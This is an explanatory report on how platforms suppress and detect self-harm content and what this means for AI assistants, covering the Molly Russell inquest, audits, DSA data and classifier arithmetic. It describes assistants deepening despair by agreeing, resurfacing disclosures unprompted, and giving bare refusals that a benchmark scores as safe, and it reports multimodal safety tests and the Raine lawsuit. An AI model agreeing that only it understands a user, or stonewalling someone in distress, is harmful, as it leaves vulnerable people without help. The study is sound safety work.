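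### Where a platform can suppress a post

Posts reach people by several routes, and a platform has to block each of them. Meta says its stricter default setting for under-16s makes sensitive content harder to find in search, hashtag pages, Explore, Reels (short videos), feed recommendations and suggested accounts. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a critical report by the children's advocacy group Fairplay and several partners, reproduces this list.

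A suggested account matters more than a single recommended post, because someone who follows the account may then see everything it publishes, and the platform can treat those later posts as ones the person chose. Several months before Instagram's 2019 ban, The Telegraph found that Instagram was recommending similar accounts and graphic images to users who liked self-harm accounts, as Kelleher reported.

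Notifications and emails can reach someone who has closed the app. Suggested searches are easy to overlook as recommendations because they look like part of the search box. In 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, found that TikTok was attaching them to videos in its main feed. The foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025) describes how researchers tapped one of these prompts and reached a whole collection of harmful videos, which someone who would never have typed those words could reach the same way.

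A platform can also limit how much of this material it shows in a row. Marchant and colleagues note that TikTok has adjusted its algorithms to mix posts on subjects such as mental health with other content. This makes sense if the danger comes partly from how many sad videos a person sees in one night.

### The Molly Russell inquest

The charity takes its name from Molly Russell, whose family and friends founded it after her death in 2017. Her inquest in September 2022 produced the most detailed public account of what a platform showed one child. According to Molly Rose Foundation's *Molly's Inquest*, she saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in the last six months of her life, and 2,100 of them, nearly a dozen a day, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

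Those figures count posts she responded to, and do not show how many Instagram chose for her. Police told the court, based on evidence from her phone, that Instagram's algorithm had recommended 476 accounts to her, 34 of which had sad or depressive content, according to the advertising trade magazine Campaign Asia. Those 34 were only 7% of the recommended accounts, but each could supply any number of posts. Pinterest had also sent her emails with headings such as "10 depression pins you might like".

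How much Molly saw on Instagram is unknown. Varney writes that Meta disclosed only what she had liked, saved or shared, whereas Pinterest's records covered much more. Meta also withheld more than 1,200 posts until less than a month before the inquest. The dark posts were scattered among others about celebrities, music and food, and Varney found no warning screens on them.

In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, the senior coroner, Walker, found that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances produced "binge periods" of images, video and text, some of which Molly had not requested. He thought these periods were likely to have harmed her if they involved self-harm content. He concluded that what she viewed had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", alongside a depressive illness. An inquest establishes how one person died, so it cannot show how often recommendations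 have this effect. But Walker had evidence that surveys lack, including much of the material itself and a child psychiatrist's opinion of it.

Pinterest's representative admitted that the site had not been safe. Meta's head of health and wellbeing, Elizabeth Lagone, apologised for posts that had broken Instagram's rules but defended others as cries for help. She warned that removing these posts could do "unbelievable harm" by silencing someone. This is a reasonable argument against removal, but it does not justify recommending the posts to a 14-year-old.

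### What test accounts have found

For *Pervasive-by-design*, researchers opened Instagram and TikTok accounts in the name of a 15-year-old British girl and spent several months looking at posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. Then, in May and June 2025, they watched 300 Reels and 342 TikTok videos in the order the platforms recommended them. They classified 97% of the Reels and 96% of the TikTok videos as likely to be harmful.

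The headline figures depend on a broad definition of harmful content that includes videos with intense themes of misery or hopelessness. The researchers considered these videos harmful mainly in large amounts. A much smaller share of the Reels promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm.

| Share of Instagram posts that | Reels, 2023 | Reels, 2025 | Popular hashtag posts, 2023 | Popular hashtag posts, 2025 |
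|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% | 13% | 5% |
| Referred to thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 55% | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| Expressed intense misery or despair | 99% | 97% | 48% | 47% |

Instagram had made more progress with search than with its feed. All the hashtags that the charity had studied in 2023 were now unsearchable, and the share of hashtag posts promoting self-harm or suicide had fallen by more than half. In Reels, the share fell from 13% to 8%, but this could be chance because the 2023 sample contained only 100 videos. On TikTok, videos promoting suicide or self-harm were more common in the recommended feed than among popular hashtag posts, and almost everything in the feed was distressing. If TikTok was mixing such videos with other content, it was not doing so effectively for this account.

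Meta said it disagreed with the report's assertions and its "limited methodology", but Fairplay points out that Meta offered no data in response. The method has limits, some of which the charity acknowledges. The charity did not try to imitate a typical teenager, and it had trained the accounts beforehand. It also had no comparison account that ignored such content, so the test cannot show how much the earlier viewing mattered. Most of the sad videos probably broke no rule. Earlier in 2025, Meta had assured the charity that it would keep looking for posts that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm, but it gave no such assurance about posts expressing depression and despair.

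The result is still informative because suppression should above all protect teenagers who have been looking at self-harm posts for months. For an account with that history, suppression had almost no visible effect. The test provides little evidence about what a teenager without that history would see.

Amnesty International's *TikTok still steering vulnerable children and young people* (2025) reports that within three to four hours, TikTok showed videos that romanticised suicide to French test accounts posing as teenagers interested in mental health. An interest in mental health is much more ordinary than months of viewing self-harm content, and many teenagers who have it will be looking for help.

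Two other tests covered Instagram's Teen Accounts, which apply stricter settings to under-18s by default. For Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds*, young campaigners used five new accounts for two weeks in spring 2025. Instagram recommended sensitive content to all five, and material about body image or disordered eating to four. This shows that the protection can fail, but five accounts are far too few to estimate how often.

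Fairplay and its partners, who included the Molly Rose Foundation and a former Meta employee, tested 47 safety tools for teenagers and gave 30 of them the worst rating, including all eight tools for sensitive content. The test accounts still received recommendations for content promoting self-harm, and pressing "not interested" did not significantly change later recommendations. Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, according to TribLive.

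A tool could get the worst rating if Meta had discontinued it or a tester could get around it in under three minutes. The second standard is harsh on a tool meant to prevent accidental exposure, since a filter that a determined teenager can get around can still protect someone who wants it. The testers also did not measure how often harmful recommendations occur. The failure of "not interested" is more troubling because it affects people who are trying to avoid the content. Some of Marchant and colleagues' interviewees had looked for a way to stop unwanted suggestions but found none, and one felt "bombarded" with content Facebook predicted they would want.

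Instagram and TikTok have since begun asking users what they think of recommendations. Ofcom's code requires a way for children to give negative feedback, but both companies also let them give positive feedback. The charity's researchers were able to say they liked videos about suicidal thoughts, and the platforms promised to show them more of the same for 30 days. The companies could easily remove the positive option for such videos and keep it for other topics, such as football.

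### Meta's own research and the 2026 settlement

Companies can study what real teenagers see, which avoids the main weakness of test accounts. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal Meta document about posts that focused on bodies, judged them or referred to disordered eating. The journalist 段 gives the figures in a Chinese-language account of the Reuters story. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers and then sampled the posts they saw over three months. For the 223 who said that Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies, posts of the kind described in the document made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others.

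In Meta's research on eating disorders, teenagers who already felt worse saw about three times as much of this material as other teenagers did, and the posts did not break Instagram's rules. The researchers warned that this was only a correlation and that some of the teenagers may have gone looking for the posts. A Meta spokesman said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences. The pattern for self-harm may differ.

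The equivalent figure for self-harm would be more useful than another set of test accounts. Fairplay suggests that regulators ask companies what percentage of teenagers had self-harm content recommended to them in the past seven days, how often, and how bad it was. Meta could answer much of this because it already surveys users about bad experiences on its services.

American courts have put pressure on the companies, though mostly over the time children spend online. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it designed its recommendation algorithms, endless scrolling and notifications to keep children on its apps for as long as possible, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial*. Meta reached a settlement with 52 attorneys general on 26 August 2026, subject to court approval, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social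 media addiction trial* (2026). About $5.3 billion of the $18 billion payment depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures, according to Rao's *Meta will pay $18 billion for teen safety* (2026).

The settlement's best-known term limits under-18s to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined unless a parent agrees to change the limit. AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control* also lists overnight blocks, a block on notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and independent oversight. These would close off some routes to self-harm content at some times of day. But a teenager can watch 360 videos of 20 seconds each in two hours, so a time limit does little for one whose feed looks like the one in the charity's test. The case ended in a settlement, so it produced no verdict on what the algorithms did.

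### Recovery accounts that lose reach

In the invented example, the penalty also reduced the recovery story's score, from 11 to 2.2. A recovery story uses many of the same words as a post that encourages self-harm, and may show the same scars. If the software cannot distinguish them, it will suppress both. Without the penalty, the recovery story would have come third, just behind the football, so a slightly smaller penalty might have shown it to someone who had just watched a self-harm video.

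Keeping self-harm content out of recommendations could affect many people. In Marchant and colleagues' survey, 39% of respondents had kept a separate account about mental health or recovery from self-harm. People usually find out when a platform removes their post, but if it stops recommending the post, they may see only that fewer people respond. They may decide that the post was bad, or that nobody cares how they are doing.

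None of the audits measured how much reach these accounts lose. The Molly Rose Foundation did find that posts offering peer support or advice, which might have helped, appeared regularly among popular TikTok hashtag posts but only once in a recommended feed that contained a great deal of despairing content. Suppression may not be the reason such posts were rare in the feed, since a ranking system might predict that people will watch advice for less time.

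One of Marchant and colleagues' interviewees proposed recommending recovery accounts instead of accounts similar to the one a person is viewing. This could help, though following recovery accounts led other interviewees to compare their own progress unfavourably. A platform could ask clinicians to help it choose a small number of recovery accounts. It should also give owners of suppressed accounts worldwide the explanation that European law already requires, because mistakes may otherwise go unnoticed.

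### What resembles a recommender in an assistant

An assistant can bring a user back to the subject of self-harm, or take them further into it, without being asked, even though it has no strangers' posts to rank.

Some assistants remember past conversations, and that memory can work like a feed's record of what a person lingered on. Suppose a man tells an assistant in March that he has been hurting himself, and in May asks for some novels to take on holiday. If the assistant uses everything it remembers to personalise its answer, it would be treating a bad period in his life as a preference, as a feed does, and he may get a list of books about self-harm. Self-harm could also appear when he asks for a bedtime story for his niece or a picture for his kitchen wall.

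An assistant's suggested follow-up questions resemble TikTok's search prompts. After an answer about scars, an assistant might suggest a question about more severe injuries, which could lead someone to a topic they had not thought of. Developers can filter these suggestions without limiting what anyone may ask. Questions about how to tell a friend or when to see a nurse about a wound would be better suggestions than ones that invite more detail about injuries.

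An assistant's agreement can deepen a theme much as a run of similar videos does in a feed. If someone writes that nobody would understand, and the assistant agrees and elaborates, the idea seems better founded, and the person may take it as given in their next message. Walker found that some of the content Molly saw discouraged talking to people who might have helped. An assistant that agrees that only it understands could have the same effect. An assistant can instead accept that someone feels alone without agreeing that they are, and ask whether there is anyone they would consider telling. This is harder to sustain over a long conversation, when an assistant's safeguards may weaken.

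Developers who train an assistant on users' approval, or judge it by how often people return, may also create an incentive like the one behind engagement ranking. Agreeable replies about a painful subject may score well even when they leave the person worse off.

An assistant might also bring up self-harm again unprompted. If it opened every conversation by mentioning a person's self-harm from last month, the person would find it hard to talk about anything else, and someone looking over their shoulder could read a private disclosure.

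### When an assistant should remember

A platform can stop recommending self-harm content without understanding the person who sees it, but an assistant may need to remember a disclosure to respond safely. Suppose a woman who said last week that she wanted to die now asks for help with a goodbye letter to her colleagues. Most people who ask for this are changing jobs, so an assistant that doesn't remember her disclosure will write a cheerful letter, while one that does can ask whether she is leaving the job and how she has been since they last spoke.

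This kind of check-in also differs from a recommendation because the assistant asks how she is without showing her any content. Some people would welcome the question and others would find it intrusive, so the assistant should drop the subject if she doesn't want to discuss it.

Suppression in an assistant should apply to what the assistant introduces, and leave people free to bring up self-harm themselves. Changing the subject whenever someone mentions it would be closer to removing their post than to leaving it out of a feed. Developers could let the assistant use a disclosure of self-harm when a request might involve danger, but not when it produces book lists, pictures or suggested questions. People should be able to see and delete what the assistant has stored, even though deletion means that a later warning sign may go unnoticed. Without that control, some would avoid telling the assistant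 at all.

Developers could test this separation with pairs of accounts, a comparison that the Molly Rose Foundation's test lacked. Only one account in each pair would disclose self-harm, and both would then make the same requests over several weeks. The two accounts should get much the same holiday reading lists but different replies to the request for a goodbye letter.

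## Recognising self-harm in an image

A platform can suppress, cover or remove a picture only after a person or software has recognised it as self-harm content. Platforms publish large numbers for the content they find, but these show very little about what they miss. An assistant has an advantage because a picture usually comes with a conversation, which may be better evidence than anything in the picture.

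### How platforms find self-harm content

The oldest method is the user report, which sends a post to a moderator. It works only after someone has seen the picture, and only if that person wants it removed. In a group whose members all post about self-harm, there may be no such person. Reported posts also often stay up. When people who had reported a post asked Instagram to look at it again, the company removed it in about 8% of cases across all its rules, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025).

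An image classifier scores how likely a picture is to belong to a category. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting it until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The platform then picks cut-offs. It might remove anything that scores above 0.95 and send anything else above 0.6 to a moderator. Instagram's classifiers can remove a post, demote it or leave it alone. They also select posts for human review, based on how severe a post is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

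Meta tests a new classifier before launch by running it on current posts without acting on the results, and having reviewers check what it would have done. The classifier learns from moderators' decisions, so it can also learn their mistakes. If moderators regularly mistake surgical scars for self-harm, the classifier will too.

Matching is a simpler method. The platform keeps a list of hashes, which are numerical codes calculated from picture files, for pictures it has already judged to break its rules. When someone uploads a picture, the software calculates its hash and looks for it on the list. Some kinds of hash barely change when a person crops or resizes a picture, so they also catch near-copies. Matching rarely confuses two different pictures, but it repeats any mistake in the original decision every time the picture reappears.

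Companies can also share their lists. In *Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm Content Spreading Online*, Davis (2024) announced Thrive, a programme Meta set up with the Mental Health Coalition. Snap and TikTok were the other founding members. The companies started by sharing hashes of graphic images and videos, and of content about viral suicide or self-harm challenges, because these spread quickly between platforms. They share nothing that identifies an account, and a company that receives a hash can investigate before acting.

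Thrive is well suited to a notorious video that thousands of people repost, but does much less about a photograph that one person posts once. It may also spread removals from one platform to another. Someone whose graphic post admitting self-harm is removed from Instagram could lose the same photograph on TikTok. Because the hash doesn't include the caption, TikTok would have to look at the post itself to see that the person was asking for help.

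Matching images against a list of known self-harm pictures would help an assistant little, because a photograph someone has just taken won't be on the list. A match would mainly show that the picture was already circulating online, so the user might be someone other than the person in it, such as a worried parent with a screenshot.

### What the enforcement figures leave out

In October 2019 Mosseri wrote that Instagram had acted on more than 834,000 pieces of self-harm content in the three months after its February ban. It had found more than 77% of them, about 642,000, before anyone reported them.

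Neither figure covers the posts Instagram missed. If it missed another 834,000, it found only 38.5% of all self-harm content before anyone reported it. If it missed 8 million, it found about 7%. Mosseri could have published the same numbers in either case. He also wrote that Instagram was acting on twice as much content as before, but the ban had just widened the range of pictures that broke the rules, so the doubling does not show that detection had improved.

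Meta still defines its "proactive rate" this way, as the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before people reported it. The rate can rise when moderation gets worse. If users stopped reporting posts because their reports had no effect, the rate would approach 100% while more violating posts stayed up. TikTok's equivalent rate was 99.3% worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, across all its rules, according to ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos*.

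Researchers can test what a platform misses by planting posts and checking which ones it removes. Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation, built a fake self-harm network on Instagram and posted 85 increasingly graphic images and messages over a month. Aaj English TV's *Instagram failing to control self-harm content targeting teenagers* reports that Instagram removed none of the images, although the researchers' own AI tool identified a significant portion of the harmful content. If Instagram had independently had a one-in-ten chance of removing each of the 85 posts, all of them would survive only about once in 8,000 attempts. But the posts all came from one network, so Instagram may have overlooked them together, and the test cannot give a miss rate for the whole platform. It is still better evidence about missed content than a proactive rate.

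The article contrasts the result with Meta's claim that it uses AI to remove 99% of harmful content. That 99% is probably a proactive rate. If so, the claim and the Danish result can both be true.

A platform can also estimate what it misses by having reviewers label a random sample of what people view. Meta uses labelled samples to estimate prevalence, the share of views that contain a given kind of content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) credits large language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. A similar fall for self-harm would be much stronger evidence of progress than a higher count of removals. But prevalence estimates also depend on the people who label the samples, and the same report attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how Meta trained reviewers and organised their work.

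User surveys are cruder but do not depend on the company. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens' exposure to harmful content?* (2026) found that 34% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen high-risk content, a category that includes suicide and self-harm. The charity published it in June, almost a year after Ofcom's children's codes took effect.

Meta has also begun to publish what share of its enforcement actions are correct. This precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in twelve was a mistake. Earlier, Meta reported its mistakes as a share of everything people posted, and said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1%. Even a share that small can mean many mistakes, because people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of each hundred billion is 100 million. Both measures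 combine all of Meta's rules. There is reason to expect worse than average results for self-harm, since those rules depend on whether a wound has healed and what the caption means.

### The European database

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to file a record of each moderation decision in a public database. The Molly Rose Foundation's *How effectively do social networks moderate suicide and self-harm content?* (2025) analysed 12.2 million decisions by six platforms between September 2023 and April 2024. The database's self-harm category also includes suicide and eating disorders. The last column of the table covers a single week in April, when the samples for X and Snapchat were small.

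| Platform | Decisions | Fully automated | Made on the day of posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 9,004,437 | 5.9% | 19% |
| TikTok | 2,892,658 | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| Facebook | 157,891 | 0% | 67% |
| Instagram | 117,615 | 0% | 87% |
| X | 16,705 | 0% | 100% |
| Snapchat | 5,282 | 0.04% | 97% |

Pinterest and TikTok made 98% of the decisions, and the charity concluded that Meta was investing too little. That may be true, but the counts cannot prove it, because they also depend on how much self-harm content people post, how strict each platform's rules are, and how often the same picture appears. When Pinterest finds a picture that breaks its rules, its software looks for copies, so one judgement can produce many decisions. A platform where people mostly post their own photographs would record fewer decisions even if it were equally careful.

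Speed is easier to compare, and Pinterest does badly on it. Almost a quarter of the content it acted on had been on the site for at least a year. But content can stay up for a long time without many people seeing it. Pinterest's own figures for the last quarter of 2023 show that nobody had viewed 75% of the violating content before the company acted, and that only 1% had reached 100 accounts or more. The number of people who saw content before the platform acted is a good measure to publish, although it too leaves out content the platform never found.

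The database is an especially poor guide to pictures. Instagram classified 79% of its self-harm decisions as concerning synthetic media, meaning AI-generated or altered content, and X put all of its decisions in that category. Pinterest classified everything as "other". TikTok, a video app, classified 85% of its decisions as concerning text. Some of these entries are almost certainly errors. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) notes that earlier studies had found failures to comply and structural problems that limit the database's reliability.

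Meta's figures are also inconsistent with each other. In the first quarter of 2024, Instagram recorded 39,868 self-harm decisions in the database, while Meta's voluntary report counted 5.8 million items acted on across Instagram worldwide. If those were spread evenly among users, about 464,000 would be in the EU, nearly twelve times the number in the database. Facebook's gap was slightly larger. Molly Rose Foundation suggests that Meta may have made errors or may count "actioned" content differently in the two places. Covers could explain part of the gap. Mosseri's 2019 total included pictures that Instagram had covered or made less visible, but Instagram's entries in the database are all removals and closed accounts, even though the charity had seen covers in use on the app.

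Appeals give a rough idea of how many removals are wrong. In the EU, Instagram removed 122,195 posts under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in the first half of 2025, 71% of them automatically. People appealed 11,834 times and Instagram restored 4,244 posts, which is more than a third of the appeals but 3.5% of the removals. The share of removals that were wrong must be higher if some people with a good case didn't appeal, and someone whose picture of their scars was just removed may not want to contest it.

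Demotion, which makes a post less visible without removing it, is harder to challenge. Instagram demoted 18,355 posts under its self-harm rules in the same six months, all automatically. It received three complaints and upheld its decision each time. Most people whose posts were demoted probably never noticed, since so few complained.

Error rates also vary by language. Across all its rules, Instagram later reversed 6.7% of its automated decisions on English content and 22.1% of those on Danish content. A caption can decide whether a picture breaks the rules, so a classifier that processes Danish poorly may misjudge a picture with a Danish caption even if it correctly identifies what the picture shows.

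### Disguised wording

Some people alter the words in a post so that search blocks and text filters miss it. They may want to share material that encourages self-harm, or to keep a support group or recovery post from disappearing. When a platform blocks the new wording, people can change it again. The number of posts containing known terms may then fall simply because people have stopped using those terms.

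Software that analyses a post's caption, picture and replies together depends less on individual words than a list of banned terms does, and can sometimes work out what an unfamiliar phrase means. But the more freely it infers hidden meanings, the more innocent posts it will misread.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 500 of every million images people send to an assistant show self-harm, and that a classifier detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the other images. These numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

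Of the 500 images that show self-harm, the classifier flags 450 and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500, which is 9,995 images. Only 450 of its 10,445 flags are correct, a precision of 4.3%. The classifier is fairly accurate on each kind of image, but images without self-harm outnumber those with it by 1,999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

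The general formula is:

precision = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance, before the classifier examines an image, that it shows self-harm, d is the share of images showing self-harm that the classifier detects, and f is the share of other images it flags. In the example, p is 0.0005, d is 0.9 and f is 0.01.

Now suppose the person has already said things that raise the chance to 20%. If the same classifier flags the same picture, the probability becomes 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.008), or 95.7%. The classifier is 90 times as likely to flag a true case as another image, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90. Odds of 1 to 1,999 become 90 to 1,999, which is still unlikely, while odds of 1 to 4 become 90 to 4.

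A developer could instead raise the cut-off so that the classifier flags fewer images. If it then detected 60% of true cases and wrongly flagged only 0.05% of the rest, it would produce about 300 correct flags and 500 wrong ones. Precision would rise to 37.5%, but the classifier would miss 200 people per million images instead of 50. The better cut-off depends on how the assistant responds to a flag. A mistaken question takes the user a few seconds to answer, whereas a mistaken call to the emergency services could be frightening, so the call needs much stronger evidence.

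Context also affects what it means when the classifier does not flag a picture. If the chance of self-harm based on the conversation is 20%, an unflagged picture lowers it to 2.5%, which is reassuring but still about 50 times the rate among all images. If the chance was already 90%, an unflagged picture lowers it only to 48%. A system that treated every unflagged picture as safe would therefore be most likely to be wrong when the conversation had already given the strongest signs of self-harm.

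Context can also make it less likely that an image shows real self-harm. A user who has spent an hour asking how to light a horror film is probably sending a picture of an actor. But people can invent a film to get an answer they would not otherwise get, so this context should lower an assistant's suspicion without removing it.

### Scars, accidents, medical pictures and make-up

The 1% false-alarm rate in the example is an average over all images. Most would be pictures of homework, dinners, error messages and the like, which a classifier would hardly ever mistake for self-harm. The false alarms would come mainly from the few pictures that look like self-harm.

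Suppose that 2% of the other images show wounds, scars or something similar, and that these account for all the false alarms. The classifier then wrongly flags 9,995 of these 19,990 images, or half of them. If the conversation suggests a 20% chance that an injury is self-inflicted, a flag raises that chance only to 31%, not to 95.7%, because the classifier is good at detecting injured skin but poor at distinguishing self-inflicted injuries from others.

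A picture often doesn't show how an injury happened. Surgery, an oven burn, a skin condition and self-harm can all leave scars, and the scars may be decades old. A fresh injury from a bicycle accident may look deliberate. More training pictures will help a model recognise visible clues, such as a surgical dressing or a film set in the background, but won't help it distinguish pictures that look the same and differ only in the cause of the injury. The training labels are also uncertain, because the moderator who labelled a photograph usually had to guess the cause.

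Medical photographs are particularly likely to cause false alarms. A nurse who photographs a wound to record how it is healing will light it well and fill the frame with it, which makes the injury easy for a classifier to detect. Make-up causes a different problem, because artists design fake injuries to look real. "An injury" is still a correct description of such a picture, and the error is to treat the injury as real.

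Classifiers also miss cases where the image shows little sign of self-harm. Self-poisoning may leave no visible mark, clothing hides most scars, and a photograph of an ordinary room can be part of a disclosure if the accompanying text is alarming enough.

Developers would benefit from assessing separately whether an image shows an injury and whether the injury is self-inflicted, rather than combining both in a single self-harm score. Software can often detect an injury from the image alone, but evidence of whether it is self-inflicted usually has to come from the conversation. If this is unclear, the assistant can ask the user.

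### When the pictures look ordinary

A system that recognised every injury would still miss many people who are harming themselves, because they may never post a picture of an injury. Bye and colleagues followed 362 young patients of a London mental health trust for six months, and 122 of them had at least one episode of self-harm. The researchers looked at what these patients posted from a week before an episode to a week after it. Twenty had posted a total of 99 images that the team could analyse, 91 of them on Instagram.

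None of the 99 posts showed self-harm. Four mentioned self-harm or suicide in words, mostly to make the subject easier to talk about and encourage people to seek help. More than half conveyed positive emotions, and the pictures included musicians, outings and a selfie after a run. Even a perfect detector of self-harm images would have flagged none of these patients, all of whom harmed themselves within a week of posting. Monitoring hashtags would not have found them either, because none of the captions contained one.

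Bye and colleagues' figures don't show that young people post less on the day they self-harm. Of the 99 images posted in the 15-day window, six were posted that day, and an even spread would give between six and seven a day. Bye and colleagues suggest, because there were only six, that young people may withdraw from social media that day, which a warning system might look for.

Twenty people is a small sample. If one patient in ten posted a picture of self-harm around the time of an episode, a sample of 20 would still include no such patient about 12% of the time. The patients also chose which data to share, and none of the images came from Snapchat, TikTok or YouTube. Most importantly for assistants, the researchers did not examine private messages. Someone who would never show an injury to their followers might show it to one friend, or to a chatbot. The study is good evidence that ordinary-looking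 posts do not mean a person is well, but it provides little evidence about what people send in private.

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but scored a critical final image at 0% for self-harm risk. In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

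If the allegation is accurate, the software most likely scored the image without using the messages that came before it. A classifier can give a picture a low score because it doesn't resemble anything in the self-harm category, and that score may be reasonable for the same picture from an unknown sender. But the score doesn't estimate the danger to the person who sent it. After so many flagged messages, a low image score should have changed the system's assessment of that danger very little.

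Developers can keep a record of risk for the whole conversation and let each new message or picture raise or lower it. A single reassuring picture should not reset the record. Flags should not simply add up either, because a person who writes hundreds of messages will trigger some false ones even if they are well.

### Tests in which the danger comes from the combination

Assistants can also fail to connect a picture with the words beside it, even when each is easy to understand. Two tests have measured this using pairs of images and text that are dangerous only when combined.

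Qu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios*, used AI models to assemble 35,610 such pairs from ordinary photographs. Suicide and self-harm account for 5,632 of them, the second largest of 12 categories. The researchers tested several models from 2024 on 500 pairs that people had checked. GPT-4o responded safely to 9% of the pairs and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 22%.

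Those rates combine self-harm with much milder risks, so they are less alarming than they first appear. One of the paper's examples pairs a bookshop with a message about heating, where the risk is fire. Failing to mention that risk is a smaller mistake than missing a suicidal message. The safety judgments also came from another AI model. The results still show that these models rarely identified a risk that nobody had pointed out to them, though newer models may do better.

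In a more recent test, *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) translated 320 prompts from an existing English test set. They gave five models the same 80 prompts, a quarter of which were about suicide or self-harm. Two native speakers rated every reply to the Japanese prompts on a five-point scale, and a third settled disagreements. Replies with the two lowest ratings counted as unsafe, those with the middle rating as safe but useless, and those with the two highest as acceptable, meaning both safe and useful. A single researcher rated the English replies, so those figures are less reliable.

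| Model | Unsafe, Japanese | Acceptable, Japanese | Unsafe, English | Acceptable, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.2% | 85.7% | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.2% | 85.0% | 5.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.0% | 47.5% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| InternVL3 | 23.8% | 28.8% | 11.2% | 71.2% |
| LLM-JP-4-VL | 7.5% | 5.0% | 18.5% | 46.2% |

The figures combine self-harm with violence, other crimes and a miscellaneous category. Each model received only 20 prompts about suicide or self-harm, so if these were scored separately, a single reply would change the percentage by five points.

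A low rate of unsafe replies is not enough. In Japanese, LLM-JP-4-VL was unsafe less often than Qwen3-VL, but mainly because it tended to answer with little more than a refusal. A one-word reply fails someone who has hinted at suicide, yet a benchmark that measured only safety would rank LLM-JP-4-VL above Qwen3-VL, which gave useful help nearly ten times as often.

The researchers also wrote the same requests entirely in words, naming whatever the picture had shown. About two thirds of the five models' replies to the written versions were acceptable, compared with about half for the versions with pictures. In one example about suicide, all three open models, which anyone can download, responded helpfully when the text named the danger, but gave useless replies when a picture showed it and the text said only "this". The models could evidently give a suitable answer but did not connect the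 picture with the question.

People who stated an intention also received slightly fewer acceptable replies than people who asked whether they should do something (45.5% compared with 50.3% when there was a picture). This is a problem for self-harm, because someone who states a plan generally needs a good reply more urgently than someone who asks a question.

In 38 cases, a model clearly failed to recognise what the picture showed. Nine of the replies were unsafe, 25 were safe but useless, and four were safe and useful by luck. Noe and colleagues therefore scored recognition separately from safety, which lets a developer see whether to improve the model's vision or its judgement.

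A content filter on the service that hosted GPT-5 rejected some of the prompts, so the model never replied to them. The percentages for Japanese imply that the filter blocked 17 of the 80 prompts in that language. The researchers left blocked prompts out of GPT-5's scores. A person in distress would still have experienced the block, probably as an error message, so a fair assessment of a product should count these cases.

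Developers want to use AI judges to run such tests cheaply and often. Without a model answer for comparison, the two judges in this study caught only 24% to 34% of the replies that people had rated unsafe. With a model answer, GPT-4o caught up to 70%, but it also began to mark down safe replies for being short. People, preferably including clinicians, therefore need to check automated scores for self-harm replies regularly.

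Neither test covers the most obvious case, in which someone sends a photograph of an injury. Both use pictures that are dangerous only when combined with the text, whereas an injury is worrying by itself and the text determines what it means. A test could show a model the same picture after conversations about a bicycle accident, a film shoot, a friend's disclosure and the user's own self-harm. The model would pass only if it recognised the injury every time and drew a different conclusion from each conversation. The injuries could be created with make-up, so nobody would have to share a photograph of a real wound.

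## How an assistant replies to someone who sends such an image

When an assistant has recognised an injury in a photograph and has some idea whose it is, the easiest reply is a refusal, which is the closest an assistant can come to removing a post. But there are no other viewers to protect, so a refusal could only benefit the sender.

### What a refusal protects

Refusing to explain how to self-harm, or how to hide an injury from family, still protects the person asking. But someone who sends a photograph of an injury and writes nothing hasn't asked for anything dangerous, so a refusal would only mean refusing to talk to them.

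Safety tests often treat these two refusals alike. The English test set that Noe and colleagues translated into Japanese counts every refusal as safe. But their own raters gave some refusals the second-lowest score because those replies did nothing to stop a harmful action. If someone asks whether they should do something dangerous and the assistant says only that it can't discuss it, it hasn't told them not to do it.

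The closest evidence on how a refusal feels comes from people who had posts removed by platforms, some of whom felt ashamed even when the moderators meant well. An assistant's refusal does not take away a person's diary or friends, as a removal can, but it may hurt more if nobody else is awake to ask.

### OpenAI's rules since 2022

OpenAI at first had its assistant refuse requests for self-harm content. The complaint that Edelson PC filed for Adam Raine's parents quotes the company's July 2022 guidelines, which list self-harm among several kinds of inappropriate content. The assistant had to refuse requests for any of these with a reply such as "I can't answer that".

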